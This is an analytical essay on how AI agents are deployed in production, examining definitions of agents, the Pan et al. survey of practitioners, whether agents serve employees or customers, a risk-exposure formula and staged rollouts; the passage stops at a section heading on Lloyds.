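# AI agents in production: tools for employees and products for customers

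## What counts as a production agent, and who its users are

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out several steps with tools, observing the results of each. When an employee reports a locked account, a chatbot explains how to reset the password, while an agent looks up the account, resets the password, checks whether the login works and tries something else if it doesn't. Companies give such agents to their own staff, sell them to other companies and offer them to the public. Surveys disagree widely about how common this is, and much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "agent", "production" and "user".

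### Agents, assistants and workflows

The term "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that computer scientists have used the word in incompatible ways since the 1970s, and that the leading AI companies still emphasize different things. OpenAI emphasizes the result, saying that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tool use. A program that books travel by following a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

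Regulators don't agree on a definition either. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal analysis, the European Data Protection Supervisor's description of agentic AI requires several agents, New Zealand's framework requires only one, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office acknowledges that the law doesn't define the term.

The most useful strict test for counting agents comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. It counts a system as an agent only if the model works in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model, which the report calls the harness, keeps the loop running by turning the model's text into actions and feeding the results back. The report classes a system without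 the loop as a workflow or a prompt, however clever it is. The distinction matters in practice because a system with a loop can change strategy when its first attempt fails, which a fixed chain of model calls cannot do.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025; "the Pan study"), by contrast, let survey respondents use their own judgment about what counted as an agent. The study combines a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 interview cases. The paper's definition of an agent makes tools optional, but the questionnaire did not impose that definition. It asked how many systems respondents "would personally describe as" AI agents, agentic, or assistants. People who answered zero could still continue if their colleagues called the system agentic. Much later, an optional question asked whether respondents would really call the system an assistant and not an agent.

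Pan and colleagues had a decent reason not to impose a strict definition. They wanted to capture agents as practitioners understand them, and a strict definition would have excluded people with relevant systems. As a result, their survey figures cover whatever engineers call an agent, and some of those systems may not contain a loop.

The loop test could exclude many of the interview cases, because 16 of the 20 use structured workflows, in which engineers set the order of the tasks in advance. One insurance system always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the agent works through each stage by itself. Whether this system passes the test depends on what happens inside a stage. It passes if the model can search the records and search again if the first results don't help, but not if each stage is a single model call with some documents attached.

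The headline figures depend heavily on definitions like these, even when the respondents are the same. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* reports a survey of 740 senior executives at large companies, 51% of whom said they had agents in live production. When asked what kind of system they had deployed, only 24% reported one that carries out tasks autonomously or consists of several collaborating agents. Just 13% said they could easily tell a real agent from a relabelled chatbot.

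ChapsVision sells software and has an interest in persuading buyers that much of what its rivals sell is mislabelled, so its definition of a "true agent" deserves some suspicion. Its report is also inconsistent about how many companies are scaling or mature. One chart puts 76% of the companies in live production, including those in "initial production", but the text describes the same 76% as scaling or mature. The correct figure for scaling and mature companies is probably 51%. The report finds true agents or multi-agent systems in 46% of these companies. If they make up 51% of the sample, that is roughly 24% of the whole sample, which matches the reported figure. If they made up 76%, it would be 35%, which is more than the 29% that report such systems at any stage. The drop from 51% to 24% therefore looks like a fair comparison. But ChapsVision doesn't count "AI + workflow" systems, which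 follow prescribed paths, as true agents. By that rule, many of the structured systems in the Pan interviews might not count either.

Gartner (2025), the research and advisory firm, found a similar gap when it surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025. Three quarters were piloting, deploying or had already deployed "some form" of agent. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defines as agents that need no human oversight. The 15% includes leaders who were only considering them, so the gap at any given stage of deployment is probably wider than it looks. But full autonomy is a strict standard, and an agent that runs a proper loop and then waits for a person to approve the result would not meet it.

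Researchers who count from documents face the same choice. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) classifies AI disclosures in companies' annual reports, and its coding rule gives no agentic score to copilots, assistants, standard workflow automation or any AI that people use as a tool. This rule may well exclude more employee-facing systems than customer-facing ones, because a company is more likely to call a system an assistant if it is for staff.

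*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies even stricter criteria, which narrowed 95 candidates to 30. An agent must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with loosely specified instructions. It must also be a general-purpose product open to the public, which excludes an agent that a bank builds for its own claims staff, however capable it is. These criteria suit a study of how much developers disclose about prominent products, but they make the index useless as a count of agents inside companies.

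Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses one of the loosest definitions, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. Anthropic sees its customers' individual tool calls but not the systems around them, so it could hardly have tested whether those systems ran in a loop.

### What "in production" means

An agent is in production when its intended users rely on it in live work. That sounds simple enough, but there are several stages on either side of it. The Pan study asked respondents to pick one of seven descriptions for their system:

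- **Active production:** the target users have the full system and use it in live operations.
- **Pilot or limited deployment:** a controlled group of users or environments has it, for evaluation, phased rollout or safety testing.
- **Enterprise-grade development:** engineers are building, testing or integrating it, but have not yet started a pilot.
- **Prototype:** an early version works, and its makers hope to develop it into a production system.
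- **Retired or sunset:** the organisation has shut it down, cancelled it or replaced it.
- **Research or education artifact:** it is an experiment or demonstration that nobody meant for production.
- **Unknown:** the status is unclear, or the respondent did not understand the question.

Pan and colleagues combine active production and pilots as "deployed agents", and most of their published results describe this combined group. Six of their 20 interview cases were pilots. Combining the two is reasonable for a study of engineering methods, since a team running a pilot already has real users and real failures. It is less helpful for estimating how many agents people depend on, because a pilot team can limit access to a few chosen users and end the trial without disrupting anyone's work.

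Surveys also differ in what they count. Pan and colleagues asked each respondent about one system, while Gartner and ChapsVision asked about whole organisations. A company with one working agent and thirty abandoned prototypes counts as having agents in production, even though most of its agents never reached production. The share of companies with a production agent can therefore be high while the share of agents that reach production is low. Neither share measures use, which the Pan study covered separately by asking about the number of daily users and tasks per day.

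### Inside, outside, and outside whose organisation

Agents have three kinds of users. An internal user is an employee of the organisation that built the agent. An external enterprise user is an employee of a company that bought the agent from its maker. A public user is a member of the public who uses the agent directly.

The Pan questionnaire does not separate all three. Question QN8, on who or what the primary direct users are, has four possible answers. Two are for agents that serve other agents or ordinary software. One is for "Humans operating INSIDE organizational boundaries", with company employees as the example. The last is for "Human customers, general audience, operating OUTSIDE the org authoring the agentic AI" or assistant system.

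This last answer groups an accountant at a client company with a teenager who opens a shop's website, though the two have little in common when it comes to risk. The accountant's employer has signed a contract with the maker, can train its staff and can restrict what they do with the agent. The shop knows little about the teenager and has no comparable control over them. A survey figure for "external" users could describe mostly business software, mostly consumer services or any mixture, and QN8 doesn't show which. Pan and colleagues describe the outside users in the interview cases more precisely, as enterprise users.

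Singapore's framework for agentic AI, as Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* describes it, separates people who interact with an agent from people who build one into their own work. Users of customer service agents and HR agents both belong to the first group, although the former are typically members of the public and the latter are employees. Users of coding assistants belong to the second. The framework uses this division to decide what training and information each group needs, and for that purpose it matters little whether users work for the company.

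### A help-desk agent with two classifications

Suppose a startup builds an IT help-desk agent and sells it to a bank. The bank's employees use it to reset passwords and request access to software, and the bank's customers never see it.

This is an external product for the startup, which built the agent and employs none of the users, but it is an internal tool for the bank, like its payroll system. The definitions above go by who built the agent, so the bank's employees count as external enterprise users.

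An engineer at the startup who answers QN8 literally would pick the outside option, since the users are outside the organisation that built the agent. But the inside option gives employees working inside a company as its example without specifying which company, so the engineer could reasonably pick that option instead. If an engineer at the bank who helped connect the agent to the bank's systems also filled in the survey, the same agent might appear in the results twice, once under each option.

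Reid and colleagues classify such products by who deploys them, so they list employee-facing help-desk agents, such as the commercial product Moveworks, among systems that a single organisation governs. This suits a report about governance, because the buyer decides what the agent may do on its network. However, an "internal" agent in their report and an "external" one in the Pan interviews could be the same kind of product. They also observe that specialist suppliers now provide agents as a service, often with engineers who tailor the agent to the client's systems, so cases like the bank's are unlikely to be rare.

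If the bank had built the agent itself, its employees would be internal users. If it later offered the agent to account holders through its app, they would be public users, even if the code had not changed.

### Access, autonomy and risk exposure

Two properties describe the agent rather than its users. The first is access, which is the data an agent can read and the systems it can change. Reid and colleagues call much the same thing the "action space", meaning the tools, permissions and systems the agent can reach. A help-desk agent has little access if it can only read tickets, and a great deal if it can grant permissions on the bank's payment system.

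Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person must approve or step in. The Pan study measured it by the number of steps a system can take before it needs input from a user. Staufer and colleagues grade it by the person's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the most autonomous end. The two measures can give different results, since an agent might take hundreds of steps to prepare a change and still need a person's approval before making it.

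The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy when they design it, so a more capable model need not make an agent more autonomous. Greater autonomy also does not always mean greater risk. Anthropic had its model Claude score tool calls for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

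To compare agents with different users, it helps to have one quantity that all of these properties feed into. Risk exposure is the loss to expect from an agent's mistakes:

**risk exposure per day = tasks per day × error rate × share of errors missed × cost per missed error**

Reid and colleagues describe risk in the standard way, by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The formula splits the likelihood into parts that a company can measure and change separately.

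*Tasks per day* measures how much work an agent does, not how many people use it. One employee can give an agent many tasks, and an agent that runs in the background may handle many without anyone operating it.

*Error rate* is the share of those tasks that the agent gets wrong. A good demonstration provides little evidence about it. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (consistent success over repeated trials), and the error rate concerns reliability.

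*Share of errors missed* is the fraction of mistakes that neither a person nor an automatic check catches before they do damage. It varies widely with the kind of work. Tests can expose faulty code quickly, but finding the flaw in a legal argument takes a qualified lawyer. It can also vary between tasks done by the same agent. An employee will complain at once if a new password doesn't work, but one who is accidentally given access to a confidential folder may never notice and has no particular reason to complain.

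*Cost per missed error* is the average loss when a mistake gets through, including repairs, compensation, penalties and lost business. It depends strongly on the agent's access. An agent that can only read records may mislead someone, but it cannot delete them.

Because the factors multiply, a low value for one can offset a high value for another. An agent that handles many tasks but whose mistakes do little harm may carry less exposure than one that handles few tasks but moves money. The factors also affect each other. More autonomy usually means fewer checks by people, which tends to raise the share of errors they miss. More tasks can also raise that share if the same few reviewers have to keep up with them.

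The formula omits the cost of checking the agent's work and of fixing the mistakes that people catch. It also gives only an average, and a low average should be little comfort to a company that could not survive one very large loss. Averages are a particular problem for agents because, as Reid and colleagues warn, many copies of an agent can share the same flaw and fail in the same way at once.

Finally, the agent's mistakes have to harm somebody. When the help-desk agent gives a bank employee the wrong permissions, the bank may suffer a data breach, and the startup may lose a contract. If the startup has sold the same agent to other banks, it could lose all its clients because of a single flaw.

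## The Pan study: whom it asked and whom the agents serve

Pan and colleagues surveyed engineers who build agents, whereas Gartner and ChapsVision surveyed executives and IT leaders. Pan and colleagues also asked who uses each system, but their results leave it unclear whether companies deploy agents mainly for employees. Just over half of the deployed agents in the survey serve employees, but that figure comes from only 67 answers, and three quarters of the agents in the study's interviews serve people outside the company.

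### How Pan and colleagues found people to ask

Pan and colleagues started designing the study in March 2025 and began with interviews, holding the first ones between mid-April and mid-May. They first approached teams working on agents at large technology companies in their professional network, then used snowball sampling, in which early cases guide the choice of later ones. They recruited again at technical events in late May, early August and mid-October, and held the last interview in November.

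Two to five researchers, none of them affiliated with the organisation, conducted each interview. They spoke for 30 to 90 minutes with engineers or technical leads who worked on the agent themselves, and worked through a list of eleven topics in order of priority. The number and type of users came eighth, after the agent's purpose, evaluation, design, state of development and constraints. If an organisation ran several agents, the researchers favoured distinct use cases so that no single institution would dominate the sample.

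Pan and colleagues then wrote a survey to confirm what they had seen in the interviews and to find out how common it was. It had 47 questions, eight of them free-text, and ran from 28 July to 29 October 2025. They advertised it at the Agentic AI Summit in Berkeley, at an AI Alliance meetup, in a free online UC Berkeley course on agents, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. They received 306 valid responses.

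The survey's response rate can't be calculated. The 2025 *Agentic AI Summit* had more than 2,000 people in the room and more than 40,000 online, according to Berkeley RDI's event page. An issue of Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025) put the community around the course at over 25,000 learners. These audiences probably overlap a great deal, many of their members may never have built an agent, and some respondents came from social media. Still, the 306 respondents equal less than 1% of the summit's online audience. A low response rate would matter less if the people who answered resembled those who didn't, but there is no way to check whether they did.

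The 306 responses may describe fewer than 306 agents, because two people on the same team could have described the same one. Pan and colleagues asked anyone who had worked on several systems to choose one, and invited them to fill in the survey again for each of the others.

The instructions for choosing a system may also have affected the results. Respondents could pick the system they knew best or the most developed one ("closest to production with the most users"), so an engineer who builds a customer product and also maintains a small internal bot could have picked either. The second option favours mature systems. It might also favour customer products over internal tools, since a product can have far more users than a company has employees, but that is a guess.

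### From 306 responses to 67 answers

Respondents had to consent and state how many systems they worked on, but they could skip almost every other question. Only 111 reported what stage their system had reached, and Pan and colleagues kept the 86 systems in production or pilot. Of the 220 responses they left out, 195 had no stage listed, and some of these may well have described working agents.

The number of answers then falls further, by a different amount for each question:

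| Question about deployed agents | Answers | Published share | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application domain | 69 | 48% in technology | 33 |
| Main users | 67 | 52.2% internal employees | 35 |
| Reasons for building the agent | 66 | 80% to increase productivity | 53 |
| Steps before a person steps in | 60 | 68% take ten or fewer | 41 |
| Evaluation methods | 31 | 74.2% use human evaluation | 23 |
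| Greatest challenge | 29 | 37.9% core technical performance | 11 |

The paper's abstract is easy to misread. It reports 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, but none of its three headline percentages is a share of all 306. The 68% of agents that take at most ten steps before a person intervenes are 41 of 60 survey answers. The 70% that use off-the-shelf models without further training are 14 of the 20 interview cases. The 74% that depend primarily on human evaluation are 23 of 31 survey answers. The evaluation question also let respondents tick several methods, so "primarily" is stronger than the answers support.

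The abstract on the conference's website is better in this respect, because Pan and colleagues replace the 306 practitioners with "86 deployed systems practitioners". The summary for lay readers likewise refers to the teams behind 86 deployed agents. However, every question had fewer than 86 respondents.

### Thirty-five systems against twenty-seven

Of the 67 respondents with deployed agents who answered the question about users, 35 (52.2%) chose people inside the organisation, 27 (40.3%) chose customers outside it, and 5 (7.5%) chose other agents or ordinary software.

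Pan and colleagues mistakenly write in the conference version that internal employees "comprise 52% of users". Each respondent identified the main users of one system, so 52% is a share of systems. A tool for forty accountants counts as much as an app with a million customers, so the split doesn't show what share of the people who use agents are employees.

With so few answers, chance alone could have moved these shares a good deal. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate by how much, and it works better than the simplest textbook formula when samples are small. For an observed share p among n answers, the 95% interval is

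(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

Applied to the 67 answers, it gives:

| Main users | Systems | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees inside the organisation | 35 | 52.2% | 40.5% to 63.7% |
| Customers outside the organisation | 27 | 40.3% | 29.4% to 52.3% |
| Other agents or software | 5 | 7.5% | 3.2% to 16.3% |

The first two intervals overlap heavily, and the survey does not establish that internal use is more common. Without the five systems that serve software, the split is 35 internal to 27 external. If the two kinds were equally common, 62 randomly chosen systems would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 37% of the time, according to an exact binomial test. At the same ratio, the survey would have needed roughly 240 answers to rule out an even split at the usual 5% level.

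The missing answers add a separate uncertainty, because 19 of the 86 deployed systems have no recorded user type. If all nineteen served customers, the count would be 35 internal to 46 external, and if all nineteen served employees, it would be 54 to 27. Neither extreme is likely, but external agents would outnumber internal ones if the nineteen skewed moderately toward serving customers.

These calculations treat the 67 systems as a random sample, which they are not. Pan and colleagues calculate intervals for some of their other results by bootstrapping, which means redrawing samples from their own data 1,000 times to see how much a figure varies. Like the Wilson interval, bootstrapping estimates the effect of chance on the answers received but cannot correct for bias in who saw the advertisement. If several respondents described the same agent, the intervals should also be wider than calculated.

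### A different balance in the interviews

Five of the 20 interview cases serve internal users and 15 serve external enterprise users. The survey was meant to confirm the interview findings, but the results differ on this point. Among systems with human users, 56% serve internal users in the survey, compared with 25% in the interviews.

Chance variation in small groups doesn't easily explain the difference. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in two groups, gives a probability of about 0.02 for a gap at least this large if both groups were random draws from the same population. They weren't random draws, so the test is only weak evidence, but it is a reason to look for a cause in how Pan and colleagues recruited the two groups or in what they asked them.

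Pan and colleagues recruited differently for the interviews and the survey. They chose the interview cases deliberately, for variety in application, company maturity and geography, and did not try to match the proportions in the wider market. They started from contacts at large technology companies, many of which presumably sell software. A team could accept an invitation only if its company's policies allowed it. The survey was open to anyone who came across the link.

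How these differences affected the balance of users is conjecture. A company that sells an agent is used to explaining it to strangers and may let its engineers give interviews, while a bank's legal department may see no benefit in an interview about the bank's internal tools. That would raise the external share in the interviews. A course on how to build agents might attract people whose employers have just asked them to automate something in the office, which would raise the internal share in the survey. Both explanations are plausible, but Pan and colleagues offer no data to test them.

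The wording of the question could also have raised the internal share in the survey. The "outside" option mentions a "general audience", which is an odd description of nurses who check insurance rules, so an engineer who builds software for them might not choose it. Some engineers at startups like the one behind the bank's help desk may have chosen "inside" for the same reason. Moving four such answers to "outside" would change the result from 35 against 27 to a tie at 31.

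Misclassification on that scale is plausible, but the survey would match the interviews only if 19 or 20 of the 35 "inside" answers, more than half, came from makers of software for other companies. The wording therefore probably explains at most part of the gap. Nobody can tell how much from the published results, because the survey had no question about who employed the users.

Pan and colleagues also list no interview case under public users, a group that matters a lot for risk, although a few of the agents may deal with the public indirectly. Two of the cases are voice agents that have to keep up with human conversation, and one company deploys customer-facing agents for a range of clients. When a client puts such an agent on its telephone line, the contract treats the client as an enterprise user, even though the callers are members of the public. The 15 external cases could include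 a few like this. The survey doesn't separate enterprise users from the public either, so the Pan study doesn't give even a rough estimate of how many deployed agents serve the public directly.

### What changed between the versions

The first version of the paper appeared in December 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) scheduled the final version as an oral presentation on 9 July 2026. At one point ICML listed the paper under a different title, *Characterizing Agents in Production*, with an abstract that reports the same three headline percentages.

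The user shares are identical in both versions. Several other figures moved, even though the survey had closed before the first version came out:

| Figure for deployed agents | First version | ICML version |
|---|---|---|
| Main users are internal employees | 52.2% | 52% |
| Productivity as a reason for building the agent | 73% | 80% |
| Risk mitigation as a reason | 12.1% | 12% |
| Technology as a domain | 24.6% | 48% |
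| Finance and banking as a domain | 39.1% | 44% |
| Corporate services as a domain | 23.2% | 42% |

The domain figures probably changed because somebody relabelled the answers. Respondents described the area they worked in with free-text keywords, and a single system could belong to several domains. In the ICML version, Pan and colleagues say they used a program called LOTUS to suggest categories, then had three people assign the labels independently. The annotators agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.636 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement), but they could still have disagreed about quite a few answers, such as whether one counted as "technology".

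The numbers fit this explanation. Both sets of percentages match a total of 69 systems, so new respondents are unlikely to be the cause. The three largest domains received 60 labels between them in the first version and 92 in the ICML version, so the same systems apparently got more labels each. This remains an inference, because Pan and colleagues don't compare the new figures with the old ones. The text still lists finance first, although technology now has the larger share.

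The change in productivity is harder to explain. The percentages in both versions fit a total of 66 answers, so the productivity count rose from 48 to 53, while risk mitigation stayed at 8. Respondents ticked boxes for this question, so there should have been no free text to relabel. Pan and colleagues give no reason alongside the figures, but they may have corrected an error or merged two related options.

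Some details of the interviews also changed. In the first version, three of the five teams that fine-tuned their models considered it essential and two did it only for certain clients. In the ICML version, two teams did it consistently and three selectively. The only external framework in the interviews other than LangChain is BeeAI in one version and DSPy in the other. These changes are minor individually, but they show how much the results depend on how the researchers classified each case when a single case shifts a figure by five percentage points.

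Pan and colleagues also softened a claim about the split between internal and external users. In the first version, they called the focus on internal users "a deliberate deployment choice". In the ICML version, they write that a design centred on human users "may be deliberate", and they attribute the practice of deploying internally first to the practitioners they interviewed. The more cautious wording is appropriate, because only a quarter of the interviewed teams had an agent for internal users at the time.

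### Conceded limits and the age of the data

Pan and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their sample. The teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas, with a few in Europe, and the survey probably over-represents people in the researchers' own professional networks. Because the data took months to collect, early and late participants may have been describing different technology, so the researchers emphasised themes that stayed the same throughout. They describe the result as a record of the "leading edge" of practice and do not claim to cover agent development worldwide.

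The bias towards the authors' networks could affect the results on who the users are as well as where the teams are based. Four of the paper's 25 authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and two at IBM Research. If many of their contacts answered, that might help to explain why finance ranks so high among the domains. Banks may also have more reason than most companies to try agents on their staff first. Again, this is speculation, as the published results do not show how each respondent heard about the survey.

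Pan and colleagues also studied teams that had succeeded, at least in getting an agent to real users. A company that launched a customer agent and then withdrew it would not appear among the 86, because the study excluded retired systems. If customer agents fail more often than internal ones, the sample would understate their share of all attempts. The survey can't show whether that happened.

The models the teams used date the evidence quite precisely. Ten of the interviewed teams confirmed that they used Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, and they named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, the best models available from the two companies at the time of the interviews. A team that decided in mid-2025 whether customers could safely use its agent was judging the reliability of those models. By December 2026, all three are more than a year old.

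The split could have moved either way since then. More reliable models could make companies more willing to offer agents to customers, but they could equally make it easier for an accounts department to build its own. When Pan and colleagues include prototypes, research projects and retired systems, the number of answers about users rises from 67 to 103, and the proportions change only slightly. Some of those prototypes presumably went live in 2026, so there was no sign in late 2025 of a large increase in customer agents to come. This evidence is weak, because it rests on only 36 additional answers, and some of them describe systems that nobody meant to deploy.

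The same group has not yet released newer figures. In an April talk, *Understanding how agents are deployed in production*, Pan (2026) presented the same 20 interviews and 306 responses. Pan and colleagues have announced an audit of deployed systems, but they appear to have published no results from it as of early December 2026. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a literature survey from November, still cites the fourth version of the original paper.

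## The case for giving agents to employees first

Practitioners told Pan and colleagues that organisations keep agents inside the company because they have not yet solved problems with reliability and security. The argument for doing so is that mistakes stay inside the organisation, employees know enough to recognise them, a colleague can take over when the agent fails, and the team learns from all this before any customer uses the agent. Each of these points is sensible for some kinds of work. But there is very little evidence for a claim people often add, that agents start with employees and then move on to customers.

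### How the argument works

The interviewees give the example of an internal "Pager-Duty" agent that does some of the work of on-call engineers. It responds to employees' requests, and human engineers can take over when needed. If an employee asks why a test server has stopped responding and the agent identifies the wrong program as the cause, the employee may lose an hour, but no customer is affected.

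The employee also has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Someone who works with the server every day knows roughly what a plausible explanation looks like, while a bank customer who asks about an unexpected fee may have no way to check the answer. The engineers on call are already at work and have access to the server, so they can step in quickly. Pan and colleagues add that organisations tolerate higher error rates in internal agents because people are there to catch the errors.

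The fourth step, learning, takes some effort. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends recording every reasoning step, tool call and observation, and keeping the records at least until the rollout ends. Without them, a team may know that the agent failed but not why. Some kinds of work also give feedback too slowly for a trial of a few weeks. According to Pan and colleagues, the true test of an AI agent's insurance decisions comes only with real consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

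In terms of risk exposure, the argument is that employees reduce the share of errors missed and the cost of each missed error, while the team uses the time to reduce the error rate. Some invented numbers show how much each part matters:

| Stage | Tasks per day | Error rate | Share of errors missed | Cost per missed error | Exposure per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 5% | 20% | £50 | £100 |
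| Customers, same agent | 200 | 5% | 60% | £200 | £1,200 |
| Customers, after the team halves the error rate | 200 | 2.5% | 60% | £200 | £600 |

The trial has halved the exposure that customers would otherwise have brought, but exposure still rises sixfold when the company lets customers use the agent. To hold it at £100 a day, the team would have to cut the error rate to about 0.4% or replace the checks that employees provided. A successful internal trial is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the success came from those checks.

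### Employees without expertise, and customers behind employees

The second step relies on expert users, who are not always employees. Pan and colleagues found that most systems, including those for outside users, require knowledge of the field. Some agents, for example, help nurses with insurance authorisation. A nurse at a client company may well judge such an agent's work better than anyone at the startup that sells it. The startup could hardly test the agent on its own staff unless it employed many nurses.

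Not all employees are experts, either. Reid and colleagues point out that software suppliers are building agents into everyday office tools, so non-technical staff get them by default. An engineer who asks for a coding agent is much better placed to catch its mistakes than an administrator who finds an agent in the spreadsheet program after an update, though both are internal users.

A colleague can usually take over only if the user is willing to wait. Pan and colleagues' interviews give little support to their suspicion that tolerance of slow agents is related to having internal users. Fifteen of the 20 cases can tolerate long processing times, but only five serve internal users, so at least ten of the fifteen serve people outside the organization. Users seem to be patient when the alternative is slower. Interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is more than ten times faster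 than giving the task to a colleague.

The first step has a more serious problem, because an employee's work often affects a customer. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system for support staff who handle such things as credit requests and changes to customers' data. Its developers introduce it in three stages:

1. **Logging:** the system records what human operators do, and the developers use the records to train a first version of the agent.
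2. **Copilot:** the agent predicts the next action, and an operator either approves the finished case or rejects it and corrects the mistakes before closing it.
3. **Selective automation:** the agent handles selected cases automatically.

This is a good example of a team learning from its own staff, since the operators' corrections at the second stage show the developers where the agent goes wrong. But the accounts belong to customers throughout, so a wrong change that an operator approves harms a customer, even though only employees use the agent at that stage.

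The argument for giving agents to employees first is strongest for agents like the one that helps with the test server, where the employee who uses the agent can judge its answers and bears the consequences of mistakes. Evidence from actual incidents is needed to show how much less harm internal mistakes do than mistakes that reach customers.

### Internal agents and checkable work

Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, and found a pattern in mid-2026 that fits this narrower version of the argument. Companies tended to use internal productivity agents where the result mattered more than the process and where a person, or a program in the case of code, could check the output. Typical examples were coding assistants, research agents, and personal assistants that organise schedules and bookings. Companies were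 also running agents for outside users, but with much tighter limits on what those agents could do.

The evidence is fairly thin. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for consultations on industry practice, and they present the patterns as a description of an early market, not a forecast. Still, their evidence is more recent than the Pan interviews, and the two teams recruited their sources separately.

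Another possible explanation for the pattern is that companies look for work that somebody can check, and employees happen to do much of that work, such as writing code. If so, who uses the agent matters less. An internal agent would be comparatively safe because of its task, and giving employees an agent for work that nobody can easily check would not be safe. The consultations don't show which explanation is right, because the internal agents that Reid and colleagues describe are both used by employees and given work that can be checked.

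### Docker's "inside-out" account

*The State of Agentic AI Report* from Docker, which sells tools for building and running software, describes an "inside-out" approach in which organisations gain confidence and set up governance with internal agents before they offer agents to customers. It says that private clouds likewise came before public ones, and internal automation platforms before services for customers.

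Docker is a vendor with a commercial interest in presenting today's internal projects as the groundwork for something much bigger. Its sample also leans heavily towards internal uses. Docker acknowledges that it deliberately surveyed developers, technical leaders and DevOps engineers, who release software and keep it running. The most common uses they reported were DevOps (38%), security automation (35%), general process automation (34%) and writing or reviewing code (31%). People naturally report agents that help with their own work, so the head of a call centre might have given quite different answers.

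The comparison with cloud computing doesn't help much either, because a company that moves from a private cloud to a public one changes who owns the computers but may not change who uses its software. Internal automation platforms are a closer parallel, but one precedent is not much to base a forecast on. Docker's figures show what organisations use agents for now, but not who used the same agents earlier.

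### Why a one-time survey can't show a sequence

Pan and colleagues found that 56% of deployed agents with human users serve employees. That result is equally compatible with every agent moving from employees to customers and with no agent moving at all. Suppose companies launch agents at a steady rate, and each agent spends its first 14 months with employees and its last 11 with customers. On any given day, 14 out of 25 agents, or 56%, will have internal users. A survey would find the same split if agents never changed users, all lasted equally long, and companies built 56% of them for employees.

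Comparing early systems with mature ones is slightly more informative. If teams usually started with employees, internal users should be more common among prototypes than among deployed agents. But the Pan study's split between internal and external users hardly changes when prototypes are included. This is only weak evidence against teams usually starting with employees, because engineers with unfinished products may have named the customers they were building for instead of the colleagues testing them.

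The interviews were a better opportunity, because the researchers could have asked each team how its users had changed. Their published outline includes questions about whether a product is only for internal use and how many users the team is aiming for, but not about who used it before. To establish whether teams move from employees to customers, researchers would need to ask about earlier users or return to the same teams a year later.

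Many internal agents may never become customer products. A company that builds an agent to process its employees' expense claims has no reason to offer it to customers, however well it works. If most internal agents are like this, a large share of internal agents in 2025 is little help in predicting how many customer agents there will be in 2027.

### Staged rollouts that start with simple tasks

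Companies do introduce agents in stages, but they mostly define the stages by task. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 138 practitioner talks, selected from 234 released between September 2024 and September 2025. One group of talks describes teams whose users had lost confidence because of slow responses, hallucinations and errors. These teams increasingly rolled agents out in stages, starting with simple tasks, gradually giving the agent more autonomy, testing it thoroughly and using feedback from production.

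Su and colleagues don't specify whether the users at each stage were employees or customers, though the talks may have been clearer. A language model extracted the main points from each transcript, three other models checked them, and the researchers kept only points that at least two of the three confirmed. Two of the authors then reviewed the results. This procedure should remove invented claims, but it could easily lose a passing remark about who tried the agent first. Conference speakers also tend to have a success to report, so the review can't show whether staged rollouts fail less often than other rollouts.

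*Position* (2026), which argues against stretching large language models to cover every business task, recommends a similar order. A company should start with frequent, repeatable work that has explicit success criteria, such as routing support tickets or answering questions about policy. It should then connect the system to reliable sources of knowledge, and after that add automatic verifiers and human checks where errors are costly. The employees-first argument relies on human checks to make the first stage safe, but this plan adds them last, so its safety at the start has to come from the simplicity of the tasks.

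Accounts of individual systems follow the same pattern. *DragonCrawl* (2026) describes an agent that tests mobile apps. Its developers started with well-understood flows, where success was easy to define, and left complex scenarios for later. People continued to review unfamiliar sequences of actions and samples of the agent's tests. The rollout widened considerably, but internal use is the final aim here because ordinary users of an app don't need an agent that tests it.

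According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), Microsoft's own research and product teams tested a supply-chain tool extensively before its release. The released version used GPT-4, was about 90% accurate and handled only the most common what-if questions. Microsoft planned to monitor its accuracy and add more kinds of question over time. The tool may not meet a strict definition of an agent, and GPT-4 is very old by the standards of late 2026. But an error in roughly one answer out of ten explains why Microsoft would want to limit the questions, whoever was asking them.

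### Lloyds tries a customer agent on its staff

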